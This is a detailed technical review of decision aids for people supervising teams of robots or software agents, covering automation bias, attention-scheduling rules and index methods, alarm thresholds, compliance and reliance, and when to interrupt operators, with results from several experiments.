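In the vehicle-selection experiment, participants with the graphs had to say after each choice whether the system's information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that people check the evidence a little less closely when they already have a recommendation.

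Adding an explanation does not reliably solve the problem. When participants had a recommendation, the extra information helped them tell good advice from bad, but it also made them more inclined to agree. Gegoff and colleagues cite a computational model in which people suppress responses that conflict with the advice, which could explain such a tendency.

People can also give good advice too little weight, so a designer should not simply try to make operators more sceptical. A designer can't learn much from how often operators agree with an aid. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them good. One operator accepts the 90 good ones and rejects the 10 bad ones. Another accepts 81 good ones and nine bad ones. Both agree with the aid 90% of the time, but the first makes 100 correct decisions and the second only 82. To detect automation bias, a designer has to count separately how often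 operators reject bad advice and how often they accept good advice.

High trust is not necessarily the cause. In the air traffic experiment, students were more likely to resolve a conflict that the aid had missed when their trust in it was above their own average. They were 1.75 times less likely to do so for each point that their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. These are correlations, but they are worrying for anyone supervising several agents, because operators will rely on the aid most when they are too busy to check it.

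Requiring confirmation keeps the operator involved, as the consent mode did. But people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them, so it makes sense to save confirmation for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse.

### What the operator knows and the aid does not

The search agent could suggest that the operator deal with an intelligence message, but it could not use the message's contents or interpret the map as a person would. If a message reports that the missing group was last seen near a playground, the operator should raise the estimated chance of finding someone there, which may redirect the drones. The agent has no basis for recommending that change. An operator who keeps working through its three suggestions could put off this more valuable action. Barr and colleagues left such decisions to the operator and did not report whether the advice kept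 operators from making them.

One remedy is to let operators enter what they know in a form the system can use. For example, the search interface let them change the probability of finding a target in each part of the map. A recommendation could also list the information it is based on, so that the operator can quickly see if it leaves out the latest message. If most decisions depend on facts the system does not have, a good display of the situation is safer than a recommendation. The vehicle-selection experiment did not test this, because its system had every relevant fact.

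### Matching the aid to the bottleneck

If operators mostly struggle to decide which agent to attend to, they need a ranking of the agents more than advice on what to do with each one. For the other common bottlenecks, the experiments point to different aids:

| What holds the operator up | Aid to try first | What to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many video feeds or readings to watch | Automatic detection that brings possible problems forward | The operator never sees what the detector misses |
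| The readings are clear, but working out what they mean takes too long | A calculated result with the main steps shown | The calculation leaves out something important |
| The operator understands the options but is slow to compare them | A recommendation with the supporting information | The operator follows bad advice or checks the evidence less closely |
| The operator rarely considers a useful action, such as changing search settings | A short list of suggested actions | The list crowds out actions that depend on outside knowledge |
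| The decision is quick, but entering it takes time | A filled-in action that the operator confirms or changes | Confirmation becomes a habit |
| Harm would follow before the operator could respond | Automatic action, with a notice and a way to reverse it | The operator is slower to step in when the aid fails |

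## Direct the operator to the agent that needs attention

When several agents need help at once, the operator has to schedule them, choosing which to help first. An aid can rank the agents by some rule and either point to the top one or display it automatically. Operators could benefit from such an aid. Crandall and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people scheduled poorly, particularly under time pressure, and most operators in their own first experiment sent out more robots than they could handle.

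### Three rules, three orders

Suppose three robots have stopped by the time the operator is free. Robot A stopped first and needs 60 seconds of help. Robot B stopped next and needs 20 seconds. Robot C stopped last and needs 30 seconds, but it is blocking a corridor, and two working robots are stuck behind it. For every second that C stands still, three seconds of robot time are lost.

| Rule | Order | Average time until A, B and C are running | Robot time lost |
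|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C | 83 s | 470 s |
| Shortest job first | B, C, A | 60 s | 280 s |
| Highest cost of waiting per second of help | C, B, A | 63 s | 250 s |

First come, first served needs no estimates. Shortest job first gives the lowest average wait, but the aid has to estimate how long each job will take, and A could wait indefinitely if short jobs keep arriving. The last rule, known as Smith's rule, loses the least robot time, but the aid also needs a figure for how much robot time each delay loses.

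The better rules depend on more estimates, any of which can be wrong. If C's fault took 100 seconds to clear after an update, the best order would become B, C, A. An aid that still used the old estimate would send the operator to C first.

All three rules also assume that nothing changes while the robots wait. In practice, a stopped robot may free itself, and a working one may run into a problem.

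### A model with four parts

Crandall and colleagues built a model that includes these changes. It has four parts:

- **Interaction impact** describes how a robot's state changes while the operator works with it, and so how long the interaction lasts.
- **Neglect impact** describes how the robot's state changes after the operator leaves it.
- **Switching time**, as before, is the time the operator takes to choose the next robot.
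- **The attention rule** gives the probability that the operator will choose each robot in a given situation.

The first three parts resemble the quantities in the fan-out formula, except that they are probability distributions that depend on the situation instead of averages. The researchers estimated all four parts from logs of people doing the task.

A simulation then plays out a mission. It draws a switching time, picks a robot according to the attention rule and simulates an interaction with it, while advancing the other robots according to the neglect data. It repeats these steps until time runs out, then calculates the score. To predict the effect of an untried attention rule, the researchers substituted it for the original and kept the other three parts. This assumes that people would work with each robot in the same way and at the same speed if they served the robots in a different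 order.

### Searching for a better rule

The number of possible rules is infinite, so the researchers considered only rules that rank robots by their state. They defined five states, such as needing a goal, needing a new route and making good progress. The ranking could change once a minute. Robots making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible rankings of the other four states. Over eight minutes, that makes 24⁸ rules, or about 110 billion.

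The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over many generations. Each generation had 35 rules, which the simulation scored. To make the next generation, the algorithm kept the two best rules unchanged and created the rest by altering and combining existing rules, favouring those with high scores.

For teams of eight robots, the resulting rule mainly prioritized jobs that robots could not do alone, such as getting a goal or picking up an object, in minutes two to five. From the sixth minute, it gave high priority to rerouting, so that every robot in the building could collect something and get out. In the last three minutes, it gave low priority to sending in more robots. The model predicted that operators who followed this rule would collect more than one extra object per mission and lose fewer than half as many robots, which together would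 raise the score by nearly three points.

In the first minute, one part of the rule put rerouting ahead of sending robots into the building, and the researchers could not see why that would help.

They also tested how much the rule depended on their assumptions. It remained the best they could find when they halved or doubled the switching time or changed the value of an object relative to a robot. Other rules did better when the time people took for the map search changed by a large amount.

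### The second RESCU study

Crandall and colleagues then tried the rule on 12 people who had never used RESCU, their rescue simulation. Each person ran a mission with eight robots in each of three modes, and the order of the modes varied:

- **Manual:** The operator clicked on any robot. Messages beside the buttons showed what each robot probably needed.
- **Guided:** The operator still chose, but the interface highlighted the recommended robots in orange.
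- **Automatic:** The operator clicked "Next" and the computer chose the robot. The operator could switch off a selection to get another.

Scores did not differ significantly between the modes (F(2,33) = 0.50, p = 0.609), and the average was lowest in automatic mode. With 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Judging by the 33 degrees of freedom, the test also treated the 36 missions as independent, although each person ran three. Comparing each person's scores across the modes would probably have been more sensitive. Still, the results show nothing close to a three-point gain.

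Part of the trouble arose because the researchers had upgraded the computer since the first study, which accidentally made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. The average map search fell from 20 seconds to 15, scores rose, and the original predictions no longer applied. When the researchers put the new search times into the model, the recommended rule stayed the same, but the model predicted too many objects for automatic mode and fewer than half the robot losses that occurred.

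Much of the remaining error came from interaction time. Interactions took 1.6 seconds longer in automatic mode than in manual mode, and 1.0 second longer than in guided mode. People who choose a robot themselves have usually looked at its situation already. When the computer chose, operators sometimes had to work out where the robot was and what it was doing before they could help. In a mission with 25 interactions, an extra 1.6 seconds each adds up to 40 seconds, a twelfth of the available time.

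Once the researchers also entered the longer interaction times, the simulation's predictions fell well within the margins of error. It had failed as a forecast because it held interaction times fixed, but changing who chose the robot changed how long people needed with it. A designer therefore can't rely on times from an old interface to predict the benefit of a new attention aid, and should measure them again with the aid running.

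Guided mode was a weak test of the rule, because people mostly followed their own judgement. Their choices matched the recommendation about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% in manual mode, where they could not see it. Random choices would have matched 30% of the time. Nine of the 12 participants did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, and one ignored them completely because they were "confusing". Several others said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they might have missed.

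Eight people liked guided mode best. Automatic mode was the least favorite of eight people, many because they could not serve the robot they wanted. However, people reported a significantly lower workload in automatic mode than in either of the other modes.

### Showing every alarm or one at a time

Lewis, Chien and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested simpler rules in two experiments, reported in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Operators used robots that followed set routes to search a simulated office building for victims. At certain points a robot developed a fault, and the operator had to steer it to its next waypoint. With an open queue, a panel showed the status of every robot and the operator decided which to help. With a forced queue, the panel showed one faulty robot at a time, and the next appeared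 only after the operator had fixed that robot or declared it dead.

The first experiment compared an open queue, a forced first-come-first-served queue and no alarms. Thirty people supervised six robots for 15 minutes in each condition. All the faults were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. People should therefore have done equally well with either queue, unless having their attention directed made them less efficient.

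With the open queue, faulty robots waited a total of 933 seconds before the operator selected them, significantly less than the 1,210 seconds without alarms. With the forced queue, they waited 1,120 seconds, which was not clearly better than having no alarms. Operators with the open queue were also quicker to select robots that had a victim in view. Operators found about the same number of victims in all three conditions.

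In the second experiment, the order of repairs could affect the results because some faults took longer to fix than others. Thirty people supervised eight robots with four kinds of fault, such as a frozen camera or a robot caught on an obstacle. The researchers had timed ten other people fixing each kind, so a forced queue could present the quickest repair first. In theory, this order clears the most faults in a given time.

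| | Open queue | First come, first served | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims in view but not marked | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False or duplicate marks | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

People using shortest job first never did worst on any measure. People with the open queue, who could see every alarm, fixed the most faults but missed the most victims, perhaps because watching the panel and choosing robots left less attention for the video. They also reported more frustration than people with either forced queue, although overall workload did not differ. The frustration result contrasts with the complaints about automatic selection in RESCU.

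Members of the team drew different conclusions from this experiment. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) concluded that a system can schedule attention effectively, because shortest job first matched the best condition on every measure except missed victims. Lewis and colleagues later concluded that the two experiments together failed to confirm the idea, because directing people had made them less efficient. Both readings are reasonable, since scheduling did no serious harm but its theoretical advantage disappeared once people had to carry it out.

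One likely reason is that operators had to work out the situation again each time the queue sent them to a new robot, as in RESCU. Another is that the schedule maximised the number of repairs, while the operators' main job was to find victims. A queue that took into account which robots were about to enter unsearched rooms might have done better.

Robots can also misreport their own faults. *Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) compared an open queue with shortest job first at several levels of reliability. With shortest job first, performance in both finding targets and fixing robots stayed stable at every level.

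### Ranking many agents with an index

A queue contains only the agents that have already asked for help. Sometimes the operator would do more good by steering a working robot past an obstacle than by rescuing one that has stopped. But an aid that considers every agent must deal with many more combinations of states. If each of ten robots can be in 15 states, the team has about 577 billion combined states, too many to compute the best choice for each one.

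Index methods avoid this by giving each agent a score, or index, based only on its own situation. The operator then attends to the agent with the highest index. The mathematics comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses which slot machine to play. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the field. If unattended machines do not change, choosing the highest index maximizes long-run discounted rewards. Robots keep moving, draining their batteries and getting stuck while unattended, which makes them "restless" bandits. For these, an index rule is generally not optimal, but it is often a good approximation.

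The usual score for restless bandits is the Whittle index. To find it, imagine that the operator's attention has a price. For one agent in one state, compare the expected cost of helping now with the expected cost of leaving it alone for now, assuming the best decisions afterwards. The index is the price at which the two are equal:

cost of helping now + index = cost of leaving it for now

Both costs include any attention the agent will need later, charged at the same price. As a simplified example, suppose a minute of help now would save one robot six minutes of work and another robot two, without changing how much attention either needs later. Their indices are 6 and 2. At a price of four minutes of work per minute of attention, only the first robot would be worth helping.

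The index therefore measures how much the operator can gain by acting now, which may differ from how badly the agent is doing. A robot at the bottom of a shaft may be in the worst state and still have a low index, because the operator can't get it out.

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, applied this method to simulated delivery robots. Each robot travels through a series of waypoints and may get stuck on the way. Its chance of success depends on whether an operator is driving it. In problems small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule's cost stayed within 13% of the lowest possible. In larger problems, it beat three other rules, the worst of which sent operators to stuck robots at random.

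The index rule was also fast. With nine robots and three operators, choosing which robots to help took about two millionths of a second, compared with about a minute for a method that looked two steps ahead. Adding a robot does not change the indices of the others, so a designer can compute each robot's table once and have the aid look up the values during a mission.

These results depend on several assumptions:

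- The robots behave independently, so helping one does not change what happens to another.
- The system always knows each robot's state.
- The system knows the chances of success and failure, with and without an operator, and they stay the same.
- Raising the price of attention never makes it worthwhile to help a robot that was not worth helping at a lower price. Researchers call this indexability, and without it the index is undefined.

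Indexability may be a designer's smallest concern, since at least 94% of the cases that Dahiya and colleagues generated at random had this property. Their model also leaves out any penalty for moving operators between robots, which is a bigger concern. The simulations involved no people, so they could not reveal the kind of delay that RESCU did.

### When a separate score for each agent fails

Scoring agents separately can direct the operator to the wrong one, even when all the probabilities are known. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves this for software agents that share one person and can either ask for missing information or search for it themselves. In one example, task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer alone. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first, because the expected cost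 is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first.

Adding task C, which only the person can resolve, makes it better to answer B first (7.36 against 7.65), because A will probably be resolved without help, leaving the person free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so scoring each task separately could not give the right order in both cases.

The researchers' remedy is to work out how much each pair of tasks delays each other. For tasks i and j, they calculate

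price of sharing = cost with one shared person − (cost of i alone + cost of j alone)

Suppose the person is available half the time and both tasks are waiting only for an answer. If each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, the person should answer the task with the higher penalty first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a penalty of 2. The aid adds each task's separate penalty to the sharing penalties for all the pairs, and chooses the action with the lowest estimated total.

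In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, this method's average cost was 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. But the method also needs each agent's chance of finding the answer, and the researchers leave cases with unknown chances to future work. In the three-task example, choosing the wrong task first raised the cost by only 4%, so a simple score may be good enough if those chances are uncertain.

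### What learning does to the ranking

Learning agents break the assumption that the probabilities stay the same. After an update, a robot that used to need help at every doorway may get through most of them alone, but an aid using the old index will keep directing the operator to help it at doorways. The aid could recalculate the index, but only after collecting enough new data.

*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. Its method estimates the probabilities from a moving window of recent episodes, much as a designer can estimate neglect time. It also accounts for the uncertainty from limited data and for how much the probabilities could have changed within the window.

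The researchers prove that the total loss from imperfect estimates grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3) × V^(1/3), where T is the number of episodes and V is the limit on total drift. If V stays fixed, the average loss per episode shrinks over time. But the proof assumes that drift from one episode to the next is at most V/T. To allow a sudden update of size d, V would have to be at least d × T. The limit on total loss would then grow in proportion to T, and would no longer guarantee that the average loss shrinks. The method therefore suits agents that learn a little every day better than agents that receive a new model overnight. The researchers tested it in simulations of wireless scheduling and a simple artificial problem, without human operators.

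Agents that adjust to one another violate the independence assumption here, as they do in the fan-out formula. If one robot takes over another's area whenever the operator is busy, the value of helping either robot depends on what both are doing. The aid would then need to score agents as a group, at least those that work closely together.

When agents learn from interventions, the value of an intervention also depends on what it teaches them. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots, a floor operator watches several robots on site while a teleoperator takes control remotely. When the floor operator or a predictive model flags a robot, the system notifies the teleoperator and switches the virtual-reality display to that robot's camera. Recordings of these takeovers become training data. An index that counts only the time saved today would undervalue an intervention that teaches a robot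 to avoid the same fault later, and could overvalue one that teaches it nothing new.

### Guiding or dictating

Crandall and colleagues concluded that models should guide the operator's attention but leave the final choice to the operator. Their scores don't establish this, because they did not differ significantly between modes. The better argument is that a minor change to a mouse was enough to upset the models' predictions, and an operator who can overrule a bad ranking limits the damage.

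Other experiments support optional advice. In *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017) tested an advising agent for operators who packed orders and dealt with obstacles while supervising ten warehouse robots. The agent looked up to three actions ahead to suggest the next task, and operators could ignore its advice. The advice significantly improved the team's performance. The search-drone adviser that Barr and colleagues tested also left the choice to the operator. Both systems recommended what to do as well as which robot to attend to, so the results do not show how much directing attention helps on its own.

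Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that people can perform much worse when they follow advice that puts tasks in a poor sequence. To collect training data, they gave 30 students an adviser that listed tasks in the sequence they arrived, and paid them for each piece of advice they followed as well as for each order they packed. The students packed fewer than eight orders on average, compared with more than 20 in every later condition without this adviser. The comparison is confounded because the payments differed and many of the later participants had practised. But the students completed every task the adviser gave them, so they probably packed fewer orders because of the task sequence and the incentive to follow it.

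For most mixed teams, a designer should start with a guided queue that highlights one or two agents, gives the reason in a few words, such as "blocking two robots, about 30 seconds", and keeps the other agents visible. The reason matters because operators may ignore a good ranking they don't understand. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that deeper planning could produce better advice, but technically minded operators followed the simpler advice significantly more often.

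Automatic selection makes more sense when the jobs are short and similar and the operator needs little background to do them. The shortest-job-first experiments suggest that people can work well this way, and workload was lower in RESCU's automatic mode. The interface should start each job by showing the agent's location, recent history and current problem, to recover some of the time people lose when they did not choose the agent themselves. The operator also needs a quick way to skip a job, and should practise using it. In RESCU, some people who never switched off a selection said afterwards they would have done so if they had remembered how.

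## Set alarm thresholds and interruption rules

A ranking of agents is useful only if the aid detects which ones have a problem. It often does this with an alarm, which turns an uncertain reading, such as how long a robot has stood still, into a yes or no. The designer has to choose the threshold, the reading at which the alarm sounds, and decide whether an alarm should interrupt the operator at once.

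### An alarm as a decision

Suppose an alarm sounds when a robot has not moved for 20 seconds. Stuck robots usually stand still for longer than working ones, but a working robot sometimes pauses for 20 seconds too. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of decision, distinguishes four outcomes:

| | The robot is stuck | The robot is fine |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | Hit | False alarm |
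| The alarm is silent | Miss | Correct silence |

A 10-second threshold would catch more stuck robots than a 40-second one, but it would also produce more false alarms. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues distinguish the threshold from the system's sensitivity, which is how well its readings separate faults from normal behaviour. Changing the threshold is easy, but it reduces missed faults only by adding false alarms, or the reverse. Improving sensitivity usually takes better technology.

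The best exchange depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, a section of an online probability textbook, gives the rule with the lowest average cost. The alarm should sound when

chance of a fault × cost of a miss > chance of no fault × cost of a false alarm

In the textbook's example, a security system calculates a 5% chance that an intruder is present, and missing an intruder is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 if the alarm stays silent and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if it sounds, so it should stay silent. At this 10-to-1 ratio, the alarm should sound once the chance of an intruder exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

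The same rule can show the fault rate separately. The alarm should sound when the reading is more likely to come from a faulty agent than from a healthy one by a factor of at least

(share of checks without a fault / share with a fault) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If an agent has a fault in 1% of checks and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, this factor is 99 × 1/10 = 9.9.

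The harm from false alarms and missed detections depends on the task. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that a false alarm might only delay a train, so people may consider a missed person the greater problem. But a false alarm also takes the operator's time and can change how they respond to the next alarm.

### Why most alarms can be false

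Suppose 1% of checks involve a fault. A lenient alarm setting detects 90% of these faults and gives false alarms in 5% of checks on healthy agents. A stricter setting detects 70% of the faults and gives false alarms in 0.5% of checks on healthy agents.

| In 10,000 checks | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 90 | 70 |
| Faults missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 15% | 59% |

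About 85% of the lenient alarm's alerts are false, even though it looks accurate, because there are 99 healthy checks for every faulty one. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate may rarely be right when it sounds, because collisions are so rare.

The strict setting produces about 445 fewer false alarms than the lenient one but misses 20 more faults. The lenient setting is therefore better only if a miss does more than about 22 times as much harm as a false alarm.

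Waiting for more evidence can also help. If the lenient alarm sounded only after two positive checks in a row, and its errors on the two checks were independent, it would detect 81% of faults and sound falsely 0.25% of the time. About 77% of its alarms would be genuine. In practice, the same cause will often produce errors on both checks, so the gain would be smaller. Waiting also leaves less time to respond. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes this trade-off for collision warnings, where earlier warnings give the driver more time but are more often unnecessary.

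### More agents, more false alarms

As a team grows, the number of false alarms rises, even though the share of alarms that are genuine stays the same. The table below assumes that the aid checks each agent once a minute and that the operator needs 20 seconds to dismiss a false alarm.

| Agents | False alarms per hour, lenient | Time spent dismissing them | False alarms per hour, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
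| 1 | 3 | 1 minute | 0.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 minutes | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 minutes | 3 |
| 20 | 59 | 20 minutes | 6 |

With 20 agents, the lenient alarm would take up a third of the operator's time, not counting time spent fixing faults, so a threshold that worked in a trial with two robots may be unusable with 20. A designer who doubles the team has to halve the false-alarm rate for each agent to keep the total number of false alarms constant. Without a more sensitive detector, the system will then miss more faults.

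An aid for several agents can also make both errors at once by pointing to a healthy robot while another one fails. The train study cites a fault-detection experiment by Müller and colleagues in which an AI system missed a target while highlighting an unaffected area. Together, the two errors did more harm than the sum of the harm each did alone.

### Compliance and reliance

Alarms influence the operator even when they are silent. Operators comply with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and rely on it by relaxing or getting on with other work when it doesn't. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply by leaving the building when it sounds, and rely on it by staying put when it doesn't. An operator who doesn't comply with alarms will leave a faulty robot waiting, while one who doesn't rely on them will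 keep checking healthy robots.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. After 20 practice trials, they did 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge went out of its safe range in half of them.

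One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. Two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect. Detection scores in the table combine hits and false alarms, and higher scores are better.

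| Alarm | Detection score (d′) | Response time, all failures | Response time when the alarm sounded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

People whose alarm often missed failures responded to it as quickly as people with the perfect alarm, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms reduced compliance, and people who experienced them took about four times as long to respond to a genuine alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also detected failures less well than people with no alarm.

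False alarms also reduced reliance. In trials with no failure and no alarm, people with the false-alarm-prone system kept the target centred less well than people with the perfect one. They were apparently still watching the gauge, even though the absence of an alarm always meant that there was no failure. An earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also found that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

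In the false-alarm-prone group, 56% of alarms were genuine, close to the 59% for the strict setting in the example above. The comparison is only rough because real faults are much rarer. When only 1% of checks involve a fault, even the strict alarm's silence is correct 99.7% of the time. Operators then have good reason to rely on silence, and the bigger worry is whether they comply with alarms.

### What later experiments changed

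Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses, but later results are mixed. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe studied student pilots who did a similar joystick task while a cockpit display warned of nearby aircraft. The display produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses in one experiment and four false alarms for every miss in another. With more false alarms, pilots complied less with the warnings, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe considered the extra false alarms justified because misses appeared harmful.

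*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* supports the original theory. Among its 88 participants, the false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

The disagreement may arise because people notice false alarms more easily than misses. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed that difference in a study where sixty students looked for a digit in blurred images. The students saw a red or green cue on every aided trial and were told afterwards whether they had been right. Misses still left compliance unchanged, and false alarms still reduced reliance. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, people did not rely on the green ones at all, although 90% of those were correct.

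A newer experiment, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), also made the two errors equally noticeable. Its 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Compliance was lower with the aid prone to false alarms, reliance was lower with the aid prone to misses, and both aids lowered trust by a similar amount. This doesn't settle whether false alarms also reduce reliance, because they could reduce it by less than misses do. Yamani, who worked on the study, called its error rate of about 30% unrealistically high.

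False alarms probably reduce compliance, and misses probably reduce reliance. The effect of false alarms on reliance seems to vary with the task. In a trial, a designer can measure compliance by recording how long operators take to act on a genuine alarm, and reliance by recording how often they check an agent that has not raised one.

Distrust of one agent can also spread to others. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked people to monitor two drones. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. One robot with a faulty sensor could therefore weaken the operator's response to alarms from the whole team, so it makes sense to fix or mute that robot's alarm before changing the threshold for every robot.

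### When to interrupt

An alarm worth raising may not justify an immediate interruption. An operator who breaks off a task has to resume it later, and the agent involved may sit idle in the meantime. Sounds are particularly hard to ignore. Wickens and Colcombe found some evidence that spoken alerts pulled attention away from a joystick task as false alarms became more frequent.

The aid can compare the cost of breaking off with the expected cost of waiting:

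chance that the alarm is genuine × loss per second × seconds until the operator is free

Suppose the operator will be free in 30 seconds, and interrupting now would lose 10 seconds of robot time in total. If one robot may have stopped and the alarm has a 15% chance of being genuine, waiting loses an average of 0.15 × 1 × 30 = 4.5 seconds of robot time, so the aid should hold the alarm. With the strict setting, the expected loss from waiting is about 18 seconds, so the aid should interrupt. It should also interrupt for the 15% alarm if the stopped robot would block two others, because the expected loss then rises to 0.15 × 3 × 30 = 13.5 seconds.

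**Batching.** An aid can hold less urgent alarms and show them together. Ten agents with the lenient setting would produce about 35 alarms an hour. Showing them every five minutes would replace 35 possible interruptions with 12, each covering about three alarms, but would delay an alarm by two and a half minutes on average. That delay would be more acceptable for a robot with a dirty camera than for one that has fallen over.

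Some evidence supports covering several problems in one message, but not holding messages until a pause. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones during scenes of about 17 seconds. A briefing before each scene told them about some of the coming problems. One voice assistant announced each problem in full, in the order it arose, until its speaking time ran out. The other took the briefing into account and might say just "battery low" when the listener could work out which drone it meant.

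People detected 85.8% of problems with the adaptive assistant and 78.5% with the standard one. The benefit came mainly in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems. Short alerts left time to announce late problems, which the standard assistant never reached. When a message could refer to two critical readings, people caught both 70% of the time. They were less likely to catch any one problem as a message covered more of them, so a message about serious problems should probably cover only a few and name each agent.

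The two assistants differed in what they announced, when they announced it and in how much detail, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. The adaptive assistant also had the exact contents of the briefing, while an aid in the field would have to infer what the operator knows.

**Graded alarms.** An alarm can also indicate how certain or serious a problem is. Wickens and Colcombe compared an alert that said "conflict" with one that could also say "traffic" for borderline cases. Overall, the extra level did not help. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when the joystick task was easy but slowed them when the task was hard. But they also cite an older study in which graded alerts helped most when the other task was difficult. A designer who wants a middle level should test it under a heavy workload.

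**An aid should message the operator only when it predicts an error**, because the operator doesn't need messages about what they are already handling correctly. *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes an aid for a bomb-disposal game in which players either worked alone or called for help. The aid learned to predict each player's next choice with 86.4% accuracy. It gave advice only when a high-confidence prediction differed from an expert program's choice.

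The aid intervened in 9.5% of rounds. Among 214 players, those who had it scored higher than those who got expert advice equally often but at random moments, those who got general tips, and those who got no help. Better timing may explain only part of the gain, because the aid also chose explanations to address what each player seemed to overlook. The method needs an expert program that is better than the operator. Supervising several robots also involves far more possible choices than this game.

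Event triggers are simpler. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) describes three language-model advisers for drone operators, covering safety, ethics and regulation. They gave no advice in a test with ideal flying conditions, but all three did in a low-battery emergency. A designer using such triggers also needs to limit how much advice the operator gets at once.

### When agents change and the threshold does not

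A threshold is right only for the behaviour the designer set it on. Botzer and colleagues point out that detection and false-alarm rates are stable only while the detector, the faults and normal behaviour stay the same. The share of genuine alarms also depends on how often faults occur. If agents learn, any of these can change. Starting from the strict setting, three kinds of drift would have quite different effects:

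| What changes | Effect | What the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Updated agents have faults in 0.2% of checks instead of 1% | The genuine share falls from 59% to 22% | Most alarms are now false, although the agents are better |
| Healthy robots learn to pause more often, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 2% | The genuine share falls to 26% | Many more alarms |
| Faults start to look different, and detection falls from 70% to 40% | The alarm misses twice as many faults | A quarter fewer alarms, which may look like progress |

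To recalibrate, a designer needs fresh estimates of the fault rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Operators can record whether each alarm was genuine, which soon reveals a rise in false alarms. Estimating the detection rate takes longer because faults are rare. Ten agents checked once a minute would have about six faults an hour, so collecting 30 faults would take five hours. Even then, the estimated detection rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Pooling data from several agents makes sense only if they run the same version and have not learned to behave differently.

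Alarm records also leave out the faults that the alarm missed. To find them, somebody has to inspect a random sample of silent periods, but with the strict setting, 1,000 silent checks would contain only about three missed faults. Deliberately placing faults in a test measures detection faster. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that handles more alerts automatically when the operator is overloaded. It would keep every hidden alert for audit and regularly send the operator a sample to review. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, but these safeguards would suit any aid that filters alarms.

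The designer can apply the cost rule again with the new estimates. If faults fall from 1% to 0.2% of checks and a miss still costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the required factor rises from 9.9 to 49.9. The alarm should therefore require stronger evidence now that the agents have improved. If the aid calculates the probability of a fault directly, its 9% threshold can stay the same, but the calculation has to use the new fault rate.

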